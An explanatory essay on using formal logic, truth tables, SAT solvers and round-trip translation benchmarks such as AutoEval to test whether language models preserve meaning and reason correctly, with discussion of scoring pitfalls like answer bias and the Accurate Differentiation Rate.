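# Formal logic as a reference for testing whether language models preserve truth

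## Logical equivalence and the two meanings of truth maintenance

Formal logic is the study of what follows from what, using notations with exact grammar and meaning. Philosophers and mathematicians built these notations to settle whether arguments hold. Computer scientists now also use them to test language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from large bodies of text to produce text. Suppose a model rewrites a contract clause in plainer English. Somebody has to read both versions to check that they mean the same thing, and careful readers may disagree. If the model rewrites a logical formula instead, a program can often determine whether the meaning has changed.

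### Three formal languages

Propositional logic is the simplest of the notations. A proposition is any statement that is either true or false, such as "it is raining", and a letter such as p stands for it. Connectives negate or join propositions: ¬p means "not p", p∧q means "p and q", p∨q means "p or q", p→q means "if p then q", and p↔q means "p if and only if q". If p stands for "it is raining" and q for "it is windy", ¬p∧q means that it is windy but not raining. The truth of the combined statement depends only on the truth of its parts, so p∧q is true when p and q are both true, and false otherwise, whatever p and q are about.

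English matches these signs only roughly, so in any test that involves translation, a model that turns English into formulas has to pick a reading each time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Logic* gives the example of a parent offering a child the toy robot or the toy truck. The parent means only one of them, but ∨ also allows both. The arrow is even further from ordinary "if", because p→q is true whenever p is false, even when p and q are unrelated.

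Propositional logic treats "every man is mortal" as a single unit. First-order logic represents things and their properties, with two quantifiers, ∀x ("for every x") and ∃x ("there is an x such that"). The sentence becomes ∀x (Man(x) → Mortal(x)), which together with Man(Socrates) implies Mortal(Socrates).

A regular expression is a pattern that matches strings of characters. In the pattern 200(00)\*1, the asterisk means that the group before it can appear any number of times, including none. The pattern therefore matches a two, then one or more pairs of zeros, then a one, as in 2001, 200001 and 20000001. The example comes from *Autonomous Evaluation of LLMs for Truth Maintenance and Reasoning Tasks* (Karia, Bramblett and colleagues, 2024), whose benchmark, AutoEval, tests models on all three notations.

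### Equivalence, and how a solver checks it

Whether a formula such as ¬(p∧q) is true depends on the situation. For propositional logic a situation is just a choice of true or false for each letter, so a formula with n letters faces 2ⁿ possible situations, and a truth table gives each of them a row. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Logic* (2023) defines the notions that matter here by means of those rows:

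- A formula is *satisfiable* if it is true on at least one row, and *valid* if it is true on every row.
- One formula *entails* another if no row makes the first true and the second false.
- Two formulas are *equivalent* if they are true on exactly the same rows. (Each then entails the other.)

Here is the table for three formulas that a hurried reader might take for the same thing.

| p | q | ¬(p∧q) | ¬p∨¬q | ¬p∧¬q |
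|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | false | false |
| true | false | true | true | **false** |
| false | true | true | true | **false** |
| false | false | true | true | true |

The columns for ¬(p∧q) and ¬p∨¬q match in every row, so the two formulas are equivalent, even though they look quite different. This equivalence is one of De Morgan's laws. The last column differs from the other two in the two middle rows. If p is "it is raining" and q is "it is windy", the second row describes rain without wind. In that situation, "it is not both raining and windy" is true, but "it is neither raining nor windy" is false. The situation is called a countermodel, and one countermodel is enough to prove that two formulas are not equivalent.

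"Neither" entails "not both", but not the reverse. So if a model writes ¬p∧¬q where it should have written ¬(p∧q), the result is too strong but still reads well. Errors in first-order logic can be just as hard to see. Karia and colleagues discuss the sentence "Every human drinks coffee but some are not dependent on it". Its second half should become ∃y (Human(y) ∧ ¬Dependent(y, Coffee)), but a model might leave out Human(y). A countermodel to the equivalence of the two formulas is a world that contains a stone and in which every human drinks coffee and depends on it. The shortened formula is true in that world because the stone does not depend on coffee, but the full formula is false.

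A standard way to find such worlds is to use a solver, a program that determines whether a formula is satisfiable. For any two formulas φ and ψ, the formula φ↔ψ is true exactly when φ and ψ have the same truth value, so its negation, ¬(φ↔ψ), is true exactly when they differ. The two formulas are therefore equivalent if and only if ¬(φ↔ψ) is unsatisfiable. If φ is "not both" and ψ is "neither", the solver can return p true and q false, the countermodel just described. If ψ is ¬p∨¬q instead, no assignment satisfies ¬(φ↔ψ), and the solver reports that it is unsatisfiable, which proves the equivalence.

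Zucker, in *more stupid z3py tricks simple proofs*, describes proof with the solver Z3 as "failing to find a counterexample". Z3's own function for proving claims negates the claim and looks for a situation that makes the negation true. The example in its documentation is the De Morgan law in the table. The claim is proved only if the solver rules out every such situation. If the solver gives up before then, the function prints that it failed to prove the claim, and the two statements may or may not be equivalent.

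A truth table for thirty letters has more than a billion rows, but practical solvers can rule out every situation without checking each row, by discarding large blocks of assignments at once. A problem is *decidable* if some procedure always stops with the right yes-or-no answer. Equivalence in propositional logic is decidable because every truth table is finite. Equivalence of regular expressions is also decidable, where two patterns are equivalent if they match exactly the same strings. For example, 200(00)\*1 and 2(00)\*001 are equivalent, but 20\*1 is not equivalent to either because it also matches 201. No such procedure exists for first-order logic, so a checker may run forever without reaching an answer.

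### Two meanings of truth maintenance

Computer scientists used the phrase "truth maintenance" for something else long before there were language models to test. *Truth Maintenance* (McAllester, 1990) traces the phrase to Jon Doyle's 1978 master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Doyle described a separate module, the truth maintenance system, that manages the beliefs of a larger problem-solving program. The problem solver draws the inferences, while the module records the justification for each conclusion and withdraws the conclusion if its justification fails. McAllester judged that the lasting idea was the separate module itself more than any particular mechanism inside it.

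A small example, which extends a rule about car engines from McAllester's paper, shows the bookkeeping. A diagnostic program holds three beliefs:

1. The spark plug is sparking. (A mechanic reported it.)
2. The rotor is turning. (Justified by belief 1 and the rule that if the plug sparks, the rotor turns.)
3. The fault is not in the rotor. (Justified by belief 2.)

The mechanic now finds that the report was about the wrong car and retracts it, so the system withdraws belief 1. That was the only justification for belief 2, so the system withdraws belief 2 as well, and then belief 3, which depended on it. The system stops believing that the rotor turns, but it does not conclude that the rotor is still. De Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, warns against confusing the lack of a belief with belief in its negation. If the mechanic had also looked at the right car and seen the rotor turning,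 belief 2 would have had a second justification, and the system would have kept beliefs 2 and 3.

De Kleer's system handles the second case easily. While Doyle's kind of system marks each belief as currently "in" or "out", de Kleer's labels each belief with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. The label on "the rotor is turning" would contain two sets, one with the report about the plug and one with the sighting of the rotor, and the belief holds in any context that includes at least one of them. When a combination of assumptions leads to a contradiction, the system records that combination as a "nogood". This affects only beliefs that rested on the whole combination, so the system can reason under several incompatible sets of assumptions at once.

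None of this bookkeeping concerns whether the beliefs are true. Doyle later preferred the name "reason maintenance", which is better, but the older name remained more common. Here, *truth maintenance system* always means a program of this classical kind.

The classical problem of handling retractions persists in language models. *Keep Your Receipts* (2026), a paper on databases of linked facts that AI agents build, credits the older research with settling how to carry a retraction through to the conclusions that depend on it, provided the justifications are correct. But a language model in conversation has no separate record of justifications. The withdrawn premise stays in the text, along with whatever the model concluded from it, and nothing guarantees that the model will reconsider its answer. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested ten models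 and found that they often dropped a correct conclusion when one of its supports was withdrawn, even though other evidence still justified it.

Karia and colleagues use "truth maintenance" in a second sense, for translation. A model translates a formula φ₀ into English (informalization), then translates the English back into a formula φ₁ (autoformalization). These two steps make one round trip, and the model can repeat it starting from φ₁. By their definition, a model maintains truth in translation if the last formula is equivalent to the first for every starting formula, every number of round trips and every output the model might produce along the way. No experiment can test all of these cases, so they estimate truth maintenance from a sample.

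The definition requires equivalence, not identical symbols, as the formulas in the table show. A model that translates ¬(p∧q) into "it is not both raining and windy" and then back into ¬p∨¬q has kept the meaning, because the two formulas are equivalent. Translating the sentence back into ¬p∧¬q would change the meaning, because that formula is true only when it is neither raining nor windy.

The two ideas share a name but little else. A truth maintenance system handles changes to premises within a fixed notation, whereas truth maintenance in translation means preserving a claim when the notation changes. Success at one is not evidence of success at the other. A system that translates faithfully may still keep a conclusion that has lost all its support, or discard one that has more than enough.

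### Meaning kept and facts right

"Truth" can also mislead because a false statement can be translated faithfully. One of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's sample statements is that everyone born on Monday has purple hair, which is false. A model can still translate it into ∀x (BornOnMonday(x) → PurpleHair(x)) and back into English without loss. An equivalence checker would correctly pass the result, because it tests whether two expressions have the same truth value in every possible situation, regardless of which situation is the actual one.

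A model can also change a sentence's meaning without stating a falsehood. "France is governed from Paris" and "more than two million people live in Paris" are both true, so a fact-checker would not object if a model replaced the first with the second. But the two sentences mean different things, since the government could still sit in Paris if the city shrank to a village. Logical equivalence requires two sentences to have the same truth value in every row of the truth table, and the actual situation is only one row.

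A good score on a test of logical equivalence does not show that a model's statements about the world are correct. Leaving facts about the world out of the test is mostly convenient for its designers, because a computer can generate thousands of random formulas in p and q, and nobody has to check whether p and q are true.

### Three uses of the reference, and a doubt

Researchers have used logic to test language models in three main ways. One is the round trip, in which the starting formula serves as the answer key. Another is to ask questions that a solver has already settled. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) generated random formulas with 75 letters each, used the solver MiniSat to determine which were satisfiable, and asked language models the same question. The third is to compare a model's own answers. *LGMT* (2026) describes a tool that rewrites a set of premises and a conclusion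 into a logically equivalent form and asks a model about both versions. Both versions have the same right answer, so if the model's answers differ, at least one is wrong, and the tester need not know which.

If the checker is sound and the question is well posed, failing any of these tests is strong evidence that a model made an error, but passing is weaker evidence that it made none. A model can pass a consistency test by making the same mistake on both versions of a question. If satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas are equally common, guessing gets about half the answers right. In a round trip from logic to English and back, a model might wrongly translate ¬(p∧q) as "it is neither raining nor windy" and then misread that sentence as ¬(p∧q). The checker would find the two formulas equivalent and record a success, even though the formula is true and the English sentence false on a rainy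 day without wind.

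## The case for the round-trip test: translate a formula into English and back

Engineers who want a computer to build or verify a system automatically have to specify in a formal language what the system should do. The people who know what it should do usually explain it in English, so an expert translates for them in both directions. In *Can LLMs Converse Formally?*, Karia, Dobhal and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model could do the expert's job. They used the round trip to grade a large number of translations without paying experts, and the group then developed it into AutoEval.

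### Why English is hard to grade

When a model translates a formula into English, no program can reliably decide whether the sentence means the same as the formula. Researchers who translate mathematics into formal languages face the same difficulty. *StepFun-Formalizer* (2025) presents a model for that work and grades its output against human-written formal statements, because a strict comparison with the informal problem is too hard to automate. In *FormalAlign*, Lu, Wan and colleagues (2025) also criticize existing methods for relying heavily on manual checking.

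Language models can do the grading instead, but then somebody has to check their grades. In one such method, a second model translates the formal statement back into English and a third judges whether the two English texts agree. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) reports that a manual check of translations put through this process found only 67% accurate, far from the judge's figure.

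An answer key written by experts is more trustworthy but expensive. In their survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) say that the expertise needed often makes large-scale grading of this kind prohibitive. FOLIO, a well-known set of reasoning problems with expert-written formulas, has about 3,800 sentences.

Even when the answer key is correct, comparing against it can mark a reasonable translation wrong. In the survey's example, "Every student passed some exam", one translator might use a predicate Passed(x, y) that links a student to an exam, while another might use a single predicate PassedSomeExam(x). Both translations are reasonable, but an equivalence checker has no information about what the predicates stand for, so it will report that the formulas are not equivalent. The comparison is fair only if both translators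 use the same vocabulary.

Most researchers avoid the need for an answer key by testing inference. They have a model formalize some premises and a conclusion, then check whether the conclusion follows when it should. This can miss errors. If a model translates "every dog barks" as "everything barks", it still follows that Rex the dog barks, so the wrong formula passes the test.

### Why shared words are a poor substitute

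A cheaper idea is to compare the model's English with a reference sentence word by word. BLEU, a standard measure in machine translation, does this by counting the runs of one, two, three and four words that the two sentences share. Karia and colleagues take the sentence "the weather status was sunny yesterday and is raining today" and insert "not" before "raining". The altered sentence has eleven words, ten of which appear in the original. It also shares eight of its ten two-word runs, six of its nine three-word runs and five of its eight four-word runs. BLEU multiplies these fractions and takes the fourth root:

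(10/11 × 8/10 × 6/9 × 5/8)^¼ ≈ 0.74

A sentence that says the opposite about today's weather still gets about three quarters of the perfect score of 1. The problem is worse in longer sentences, because a single "not" affects only the few runs of words that contain it. Adding "not" to the middle of a sentence of thirty different words would leave a score of about 0.91.

Good paraphrases score badly. The example response in AutoEval's prompt, "The sun was bright the day before whilst it is raining today", means much the same as the original sentence, but the two share no sequence of four words. One of the four fractions is therefore zero, which makes the whole score zero.

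### A formula at both ends

Karia and colleagues avoid these problems by grading only the formula that comes back from the round trip. If both translations are correct, that formula must be equivalent to the original, however the English is worded. So if the checker finds a countermodel, we know that at least one translation was wrong without anyone having to read the English.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) cites earlier uses of the round-trip test in machine translation and in programming, where researchers compared the original and rebuilt programs by running tests on them. Logic allows a better comparison at the end of the round trip. No procedure can decide whether one English text supports another, so researchers estimate it with trained models. A solver can often settle whether two formulas are equivalent, and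 its answer covers every possible situation, whereas hand-written tests cover only the cases their author thought of.

A round trip is easier to check if it starts from a formula than if it starts from English. A later draft of *Can LLMs Converse Formally?* considers going from English to English, but notes that good checkers for that comparison are hard to find. Amrollahi and colleagues also start from English, with 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, but they add a third translation so that they have two formulas to compare. Nobody has a correct formula for those rules, so both formulas could misstate the law in the same way. In AutoEval, the program generates the starting formula, so that formula is "its own reference", as Amrollahi and colleagues put it. This measures how well a model translates, but it doesn't produce a trustworthy formalization of any text that somebody needs.

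Generated formulas also reduce the risk that a model has memorized the test. Once any test's questions and answers are on the internet, they can end up in the training data of later models, and a high score may then reflect memory. This can happen with FOLIO and with HumanEval, a popular set of programming problems. A tester with a formula generator can make new questions. With twelve letters and only "and" and "or", there are more than 10²⁸ ways to write a formula with twenty connectives, even before counting the placements of brackets, so a model is very unlikely to have seen a given one before.

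This protects against memorized answers but not against practice. A developer could train a model on millions of formulas from the same generator, and Karia and colleagues suggest using the output of their tests as training data. Such a model might well get better at translating formulas, but its score would be weaker evidence of how it handles kinds of text it had not practised on.

### One round, step by step

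Here is the procedure, with the authors' own example.

1. A program applies the rules of a grammar at random until it has a complete formula, in this case p1∧p2∧p1.
2. It attaches a vocabulary that gives the symbols a meaning. Here p1 is "it is raining today" and p2 is "it was sunny yesterday".
3. The model receives the formula and the vocabulary, with instructions to describe the formula in natural language so that a reader could reconstruct it. It might write, "The weather status was sunny yesterday whilst it is raining today."
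4. The tester clears the model's context, meaning the text that the model can draw on when it writes. Only the English description goes forward.
5. The model receives the description and a vocabulary, with instructions to output a formula and nothing else. It might write p1∧p2.
6. An equivalence checker compares p1∧p2 with p1∧p2∧p1.

The two formulas look different because the model changed the order and dropped the repeated p1. But each is true exactly when p1 and p2 are both true, so the checker finds them equivalent and the model passes. It should pass, because repeating that it is raining adds nothing. If the model had written p1∨p2, the checker could have returned a countermodel in which it is raining today but was not sunny yesterday.

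In the slides for a 2025 workshop, Karia and colleagues use a slightly different sentence, which ends "whilst it is raining heavily today". It also passes, although the formula doesn't specify that the rain is heavy. The checker can detect only differences that the vocabulary can express. This vocabulary has no symbol for heavy rain, so "heavily" is lost when the sentence is translated back into a formula.

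If the English description contained the formula itself, the model could copy it back even after its context was cleared. The prompt therefore forbids copying the formula into the description, and scripts check the English for formal notation. Proposition names are exempt because most of the packaged tests require the model to include them in the description.

As a result, much of the English in AutoEval is less natural than the weather example suggests. The propositional prompts use names with no meanings attached. For the formula p5∨¬p12∨¬p4, a sample description in the prompts contains the phrase "three propositions: p5, the negation of p12, and the negation of p4", which is close to reading the formula aloud. Doing this well requires a model to keep track of structure, but not to work out which proposition an ordinary sentence expresses.

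For logic, the checker is a program such as Z3 or Prover9. For regular expressions, AutoEval converts each pattern into a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads a string one character at a time and moves between a fixed set of states. Every pattern has a smallest automaton, and two patterns match the same strings exactly when their smallest automata are identical apart from the names of the states. If the software cannot parse the model's output, AutoEval records it as syntactically non-compliant.

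### From all formulas to a sample

Truth maintenance in translation, as defined earlier, requires every series of round trips to end in a formula equivalent to the first. Karia and colleagues write such a series as

φ₀ → ψ₀ → φ₁ → ψ₁ → … → φₙ

where each φ is a formula and each ψ is the English between two formulas. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same formula can lead to many different series.

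The definition covers series of any length n, but AutoEval's scores use only one round. This is reasonable because a model that never fails a single round, whatever formula it starts from, won't fail over a longer series either. Each formula in the series is equivalent to the one before it, so φₙ is equivalent to φ₀ for any n.

If a model makes mistakes, its score on one round doesn't determine how well it will do over longer chains. If it passes 90% of single rounds and the rounds are independent, only about 35% of formulas will come through ten rounds correctly. But the rounds may not be independent. A model that has reduced p1∧p2∧p1 to p1∧p2 has an easier formula to translate next time and might keep returning p1∧p2 indefinitely, in which case most of the damage would happen in the first round.

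A single failure shows that a model does not meet the definition, but a model could pass any number of tests and still not meet it. AutoEval has 500 expressions at each level of complexity, so the usual 95% margin of error at each level is at most about four percentage points either way. Even if a model passed all 500, its true failure rate at that level could still be around 0.6%.

Karia and colleagues normally take one answer per expression to save money. To check how much luck affects the scores, they ran a tenth of each dataset ten times with four of the models. The results varied little for the two logics and more for regular expressions, where the standard deviation was still below 20%.

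### The grammars and the datasets

A grammar here is a short list of rules for building expressions. The rules for propositional logic allow an unfinished piece, S, to become (S∧S), (S∨S) or (¬S), or to end as a letter or a negated letter. The example formula could arise like this:

S ⇒ (S∧S) ⇒ ((S∧S)∧S) ⇒ ((p1∧p2)∧p1)

A more restrictive grammar produces formulas in 3-CNF, which are made of clauses joined by "and". Each clause has three variables, any of which may be negated, joined by "or". An example is (p1∨¬p4∨p7)∧(¬p2∨p4∨p9). The grammar for first-order logic combines predicates with "and", "or" and "not", and puts any quantifiers in front. The grammar for regular expressions builds patterns from characters, brackets and the asterisk.

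Karia and colleagues use these four grammars to make five datasets. The bracketed numbers in the table give the vocabulary size, so PL(12) has twelve propositions and FOL(8, 12) has eight predicates and twelve objects.

| Dataset | Contents | Approximate size | Maximum complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-CNF(12) | Three-letter clauses joined by "and" | 10,000 | 59 operators |
| PL(12) | Propositional formulas of any shape | 20,000 | 40 operators |
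| FOL(8, 12)–S | First-order formulas with invented names | 19,000 | 37 operators |
| FOL(8, 12)–E | First-order formulas with English names | 19,000 | 37 operators |
| RE(2) | Regular expressions over the characters 0 and 1 | 20,000 | Tree depth 40 |

Tree depth is the number of layers of rules the generator applied to build an expression. The datasets contain about 85,000 unique examples. Each example has two prompts, one with two worked examples and one with none, for a total of about 170,000 prompts.

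The last of the first-order datasets comes closest to everyday language. Its predicates are verbs from VerbNet, a database of English verbs, and its objects have people's names from a program that generates fake data. For example, the formula Boom(Richard)∧Exercise(Yolonda) is translated as "Richard experiences a boom, and Yolonda engages in exercise". The sentence is grammatical, but it seems unlikely that anyone would need to say it.

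The generator builds a large pool of expressions, sorts it by complexity and draws the same number from each level, because random growth alone would not give equal numbers of short and long expressions. It fills in the letters and names last. About a tenth of the examples have the same structure as another example and differ only in vocabulary, as p1∧p2 and p2∧p1 do. These examples help reveal whether a model is sensitive to the order of the letters.

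The generator can in principle produce any expression its grammar allows, but the grammars omit a good deal. None of the logical grammars contains → or ↔, so models are not tested on "if" unless somebody adds a rule for it. All quantifiers come at the front, so the formula about humans and coffee in the previous section could not appear as written. In the regular expressions, a bracketed group can begin only at the left end of the pattern, which rules out 200(00)\*1, the paper's own example. A user can supply a different grammar if a checker exists for the language it generates, but scores on the packaged datasets apply to these particular kinds of expression.

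### What the scores measure

AutoEval reports two main scores. The *parameterized* score is the share of expressions at one level of complexity that are still equivalent to the original after the round trip. A model therefore has separate scores for formulas with one operator, two operators and so on, which can be plotted as a curve.

The *calibrated* score reduces the curve to one number. The tester chooses a maximum complexity d and calculates the share of successes among all expressions up to d, with equally many from each level. Suppose a model passes 90% of formulas with one operator, 80% with two and 70% with three. If the tester counts from one operator upwards and sets d to three, the calibrated score is 80%. A higher d usually gives a lower score, so the score means little unless d is stated. The choice of d is meant to match the intended use. When Karia and colleagues compare AutoEval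 with FOLIO, for instance, they count only formulas with up to six operators, because few of FOLIO's premises have more.

AutoEval also tests whether a language model could replace the formal checker. The tester shows the model the starting formula and the formula that came back, and asks whether they are equivalent. AutoEval then compares the model's answers with the checker's. The model's F1 score is high only if it recognizes most of the equivalent pairs and is usually right when it calls a pair equivalent.

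A confusing prompt could also cause a low score. To guard against this, the authors revised their prompts until at least one model passed 95% of the round trips on 3-CNF, whose formulas a model can describe clause by clause. This is good evidence that the instructions are intelligible, but weaker evidence that they suit deeply nested formulas. The hard part of translating those is saying in English which words belong together, and a different prompt might have suggested a better way to do that.

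### What changed from the first version

The March 2024 paper already had the central idea. One copy of a model described a formula in English, a second copy rebuilt the formula from that description, and Z3 or Prover9 compared the result with the original. But the paper covered only propositional and first-order logic, its datasets had just 400 formulas each, and it did not define truth maintenance over repeated rounds.

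The propositional formulas also had only three letters, compared with twelve in AutoEval. A truth table for three letters has eight rows, so every possible formula is equivalent to one of 256. With twelve letters, the table has 4,096 rows and there are 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ different meanings. A wrong formula is therefore much less likely to be equivalent to the right one by luck, at least if it uses most of the letters.

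AutoEval added regular expressions, the test of models as checkers, an estimate of how often errors cancel out, and a comparison with other benchmarks. It dropped partial credit. The first version reported, alongside the pass rate, how much of the truth table the returned formula got right. A model that turned "not both" into "neither" would have scored 50% on that measure, because the two formulas agree on two of the four rows, but the same answer counts as a failure in AutoEval.

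## The case for questions that a solver has already answered

To complete a round trip, a model has to describe a formula accurately and then read its own description, but it doesn't have to work out whether the formula can be true or what follows from it. Researchers who want to test inference therefore ask the model directly whether a conclusion follows from given premises or whether a formula is satisfiable. A solver finds the answers beforehand, so nobody has to label the questions by hand.

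### Translation and inference come apart

*LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) tested the two abilities separately, along with a third. Models had to translate sentences into first-order logic, pick which of six candidate conclusions followed from some premises, and show that an argument was invalid by describing a situation in which its premises are true and its conclusion false. One example is, in effect, the argument that Zindle is a rath because all raths are uffish and Zindle is uffish. The argument fails in a world with two uffish things, where one is a rath and the other, Zindle, is not. Half of the translation and validity questions use nonsense words, so that knowledge of the world can't help. All the formulas come from a decidable part of first-order logic, and Z3 checked the answers.

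GPT-4o picked the right conclusions 86.3% of the time but could build a refuting situation for only 10.0% of the invalid arguments. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 95.2% and 13.3%. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model (trained to work through a problem at length before it answers), scored above 95% on all three tasks, so these gaps are not a fixed feature of language models.

Rabern and colleagues also trained a small Llama model on 100,000 translation examples. Its translation score rose from 8.3% to 95.0%, while its score on picking conclusions rose only from 36.7% to 39.7%. With 300 questions, a change that small could be chance. So a model can become very good at translating while staying poor at inference, and a high round-trip score alone can't rule out poor inference.

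### Random formulas and a threshold

A question in English still tests reading as well as inference. The simplest way to avoid this is to give the model a formula and ask whether it is satisfiable. This problem is called 3-SAT when the formula is in 3-CNF, with three literals in every clause. *Can Large Language Models Reason?* (2024) uses 3-SAT to test reasoning because many problems in planning, logic and constraint satisfaction can be reduced to it.

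A clause such as (p∨¬q∨r) is false for only one of the eight combinations of its letters, here p false, q true and r false. Each clause therefore rules out an eighth of all assignments, and the formula is satisfiable if at least one assignment makes every clause true. As clauses are added, large random formulas change abruptly from almost always satisfiable to almost never satisfiable. This happens at about 4.26 clauses per letter, or about 320 clauses for 75 letters. Formulas near this threshold are the hardest for solvers.

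*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, by Zhang, Chen and Chen, used this threshold to test 12 models on more than 2,700 random 3-SAT formulas, all labelled by MiniSat. The first experiment used formulas with 75 letters, 320 at each of five clause-to-letter ratios from 3.5 to 5.5. The share of formulas that a model classifies as satisfiable should fall from nearly all to nearly none over that range.

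Most models called nearly every formula satisfiable even as clauses were added, so their accuracy was close to 100% at a ratio of 3.5 and close to zero from 5.0 upwards. GPT-5 and o1 did much better on the dense formulas. Only GPT-5's share of "satisfiable" answers fell steadily, but it fell later and more gradually than it should have. The models also had to report how many decisions they had made and how much they had backtracked. A solver makes the most decisions near the threshold, but the models' reported counts showed no such pattern, and the authors did not use them as evidence.

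All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are little evidence of the limits of newer ones. The problem with scoring applies to newer models too. If 80% of the formulas in a test are satisfiable, a model that always answers "satisfiable" is 80% accurate without checking any of them.

Something similar happened in LogiEval, a set of yes-or-no reasoning questions that Karia and colleagues compared with AutoEval. The right answer to about 80% of its first-order questions was "yes". Llama 3.1 8B, which mostly answered "yes", scored 0.68. GPT-4o-mini scored only 0.56, which Karia and colleagues attribute to it trying to reason and sometimes answering "no".

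### Matched pairs

Zhang, Chen and Chen address this by testing each model on pairs of formulas that look almost the same but have different answers. For example, eight clauses can be made using each of p, q and r once, from (p∨q∨r) to (¬p∨¬q∨¬r). Each rules out a different one of the eight possible assignments, so a formula that joins all eight clauses is unsatisfiable. Adding one negation sign, so that (p∨q∨r) becomes (¬p∨q∨r), makes the formula satisfiable. The new clause duplicates one already in the formula, and nothing now rules out the assignment that makes all three letters false.

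To make their pairs, they first collected unsatisfiable formulas with ratios between 3.5 and 4.0, where most random formulas are satisfiable. A program then tried editing each one, first by negating a letter or removing its negation, then by swapping in another letter, then by deleting a clause, and stopped as soon as MiniSat found the result satisfiable. The two formulas in a pair have the same letters and differ by at most one clause in length, so their size is almost no help in telling which one is satisfiable.

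A model gets credit for a pair only if it judges both formulas correctly. The share of pairs that it gets right is its *Accurate Differentiation Rate*, or ADR:

ADR = (pairs with both answers correct) ÷ (all pairs)

The table compares this with ordinary accuracy for four imaginary models.

| How the model answers | Accuracy when 80% are satisfiable | Accuracy on matched pairs | ADR |
|---|---|---|---|
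| Always "satisfiable" | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| Tosses a fair coin | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| "Satisfiable" nine times in ten, at random | 74% | 50% | 9% |
| Right on every satisfiable formula and on 60% of the others | 92% | 80% | 60% |

The coin gets both answers right with probability ½ × ½, or 25%. This is the highest expected score for random guessing, because favouring either answer lowers it. An ADR below 25% therefore usually means that a model is biased towards one answer, not that it has learned to be wrong.

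ADR can also never be higher than accuracy on the same pairs, so a gap between the two isn't evidence of anything by itself. Zhang, Chen and Chen tested GPT-5 on matched pairs of graph-colouring problems, where it had an accuracy of 0.77 and an ADR of 0.60. That ADR is what we'd expect from the accuracy, because a model that is right 77% of the time, independently on each problem, would get both members of a pair right about 59% of the time. They nevertheless take the difference as a sign that the usual measures overstate reasoning. ADR is most useful when a model is much better at one kind of formula than at the other, which accuracy can hide.

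The same caution applies to scores on unsatisfiable problems alone. In *SATBench*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2025) turned formulas into 2,100 story puzzles and found that the best model, o4-mini, was right on 65.0% of the hard unsatisfiable ones. They compare this with 50% for guessing, but a model that always answered "unsatisfiable" would score 100% on that group, so we also need o4-mini's score on the satisfiable puzzles.

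### Results by size

Zhang, Chen and Chen used 70 matched pairs of 3-SAT formulas at each size. ADR was close to 1 for the smallest formulas and fell as the number of letters grew. At 25 letters, GPT-5 still had an ADR of 0.79, plus or minus about 0.10. The models without special training in reasoning typically had an ADR below 0.2 by that size but an accuracy still around 50%, a combination that a strong lean towards "satisfiable" produces.

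At 50 letters GPT-5's ADR was 0.35, but only about 20% of its runs finished before the time limit. The score must leave out the unfinished runs, because it could not be above about 0.2 if they counted as failures. How GPT-5 would have done on those runs is hard to predict, and the formulas that took too long may well have been the harder ones.

The authors also tested the models on matched pairs of 2-SAT formulas, which are much easier in principle because each clause has only two letters. The clause (p∨q) means that if p is false, q must be true, so a solver can follow a chain of such steps from letter to letter. The formula is unsatisfiable exactly when there is some letter that must be false if it is true and must be true if it is false. GPT-5 kept a high ADR at every size it was given, from 10 to 50 letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model dipped at 25 letters, and Claude Opus 4 failed almost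 every pair with more than ten. GPT-5's trouble with 3-SAT evidently had some cause beyond the difficulty of keeping track of fifty letters.

A model may answer "satisfiable" by guessing, so the prompt also told it to give a truth value for each letter. A program can check this assignment by confirming that every clause contains something true. A random assignment satisfies every clause of a random formula with 25 letters and 100 clauses only about once in 630,000 tries. Models with a higher ADR also gave valid assignments more often, which is good evidence that their scores partly reflect real work on the formulas. An answer of "unsatisfiable" has no equally simple check, because the model has to rule out every assignment but gives only its verdict.

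### The same problem in another form

If a model understands a problem, it should give the same answer when the problem is put differently. Zhang, Chen and Chen converted their matched pairs of formulas into two other problems. In vertex cover, the model has to decide whether some set of at most k points in a network touches every link. In the packing problem, it has to decide whether objects can be placed in a three-dimensional grid under given rules. The conversions preserve the answer, so a valid cover or packing exists exactly when the original formula is satisfiable.

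| | Vertex cover | 3D packing |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict as on the formula, all models together | 75.3% | 80.2% |
| When the verdicts differed, right on the formula | 73% | 53% |
| When the verdicts differed, right on the new form | 27% | 47% |

The authors take the agreement as a sign that models apply stable rules regardless of form. I would put less weight on it because the models are biased.

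 A model that answers yes to every question agrees with itself 100% of the time and understands nothing.

At 25 letters, GPT-5's ADR was 0.79 on the formulas and about 0.27 on vertex cover, close to what coin flips would score. Length may explain part of the drop, because the textbook conversion turns a formula with 25 letters and 100 clauses into a network with 350 points and 625 links, which gives the model much more to read. GPT-5's success therefore depended on how the problem was presented, but these scores can't establish whether the unfamiliar form or the extra length caused the drop.

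### Models as judges of equivalence

To test whether a model could replace AutoEval's formal checker, Karia and colleagues used the pairs of expressions from GPT-4o's round trips. They asked each model to explain its reasoning and then answer yes or no: are the two expressions in the pair equivalent?

On 3-CNF formulas every model was nearly perfect, however long the formulas were. But GPT-4o had translated nearly all of these formulas correctly, so the right answer was nearly always yes. If a share s of the pairs is equivalent, a judge that always says yes has a precision of s and a recall of 1, which gives

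F1 = 2s ÷ (1 + s)

When 95% of the pairs are equivalent, this judge's F1 score is 0.97. Karia and colleagues therefore conclude only that models can recognize equivalent 3-CNF formulas as equivalent. Few of these pairs were non-equivalent, so they are a weak test of whether models can recognize non-equivalent formulas.

On the other datasets the F1 scores fell sharply as expressions grew, and the authors conclude that models can't replace the checker except on toy expressions. The formula above is a reason for some caution here too, because GPT-4o made more translation errors on longer expressions, so fewer of the pairs were equivalent. The always-yes judge's F1 would drop from 0.97 to 0.67 when half the pairs are equivalent, and to 0.33 when a fifth are, without its judging any worse.

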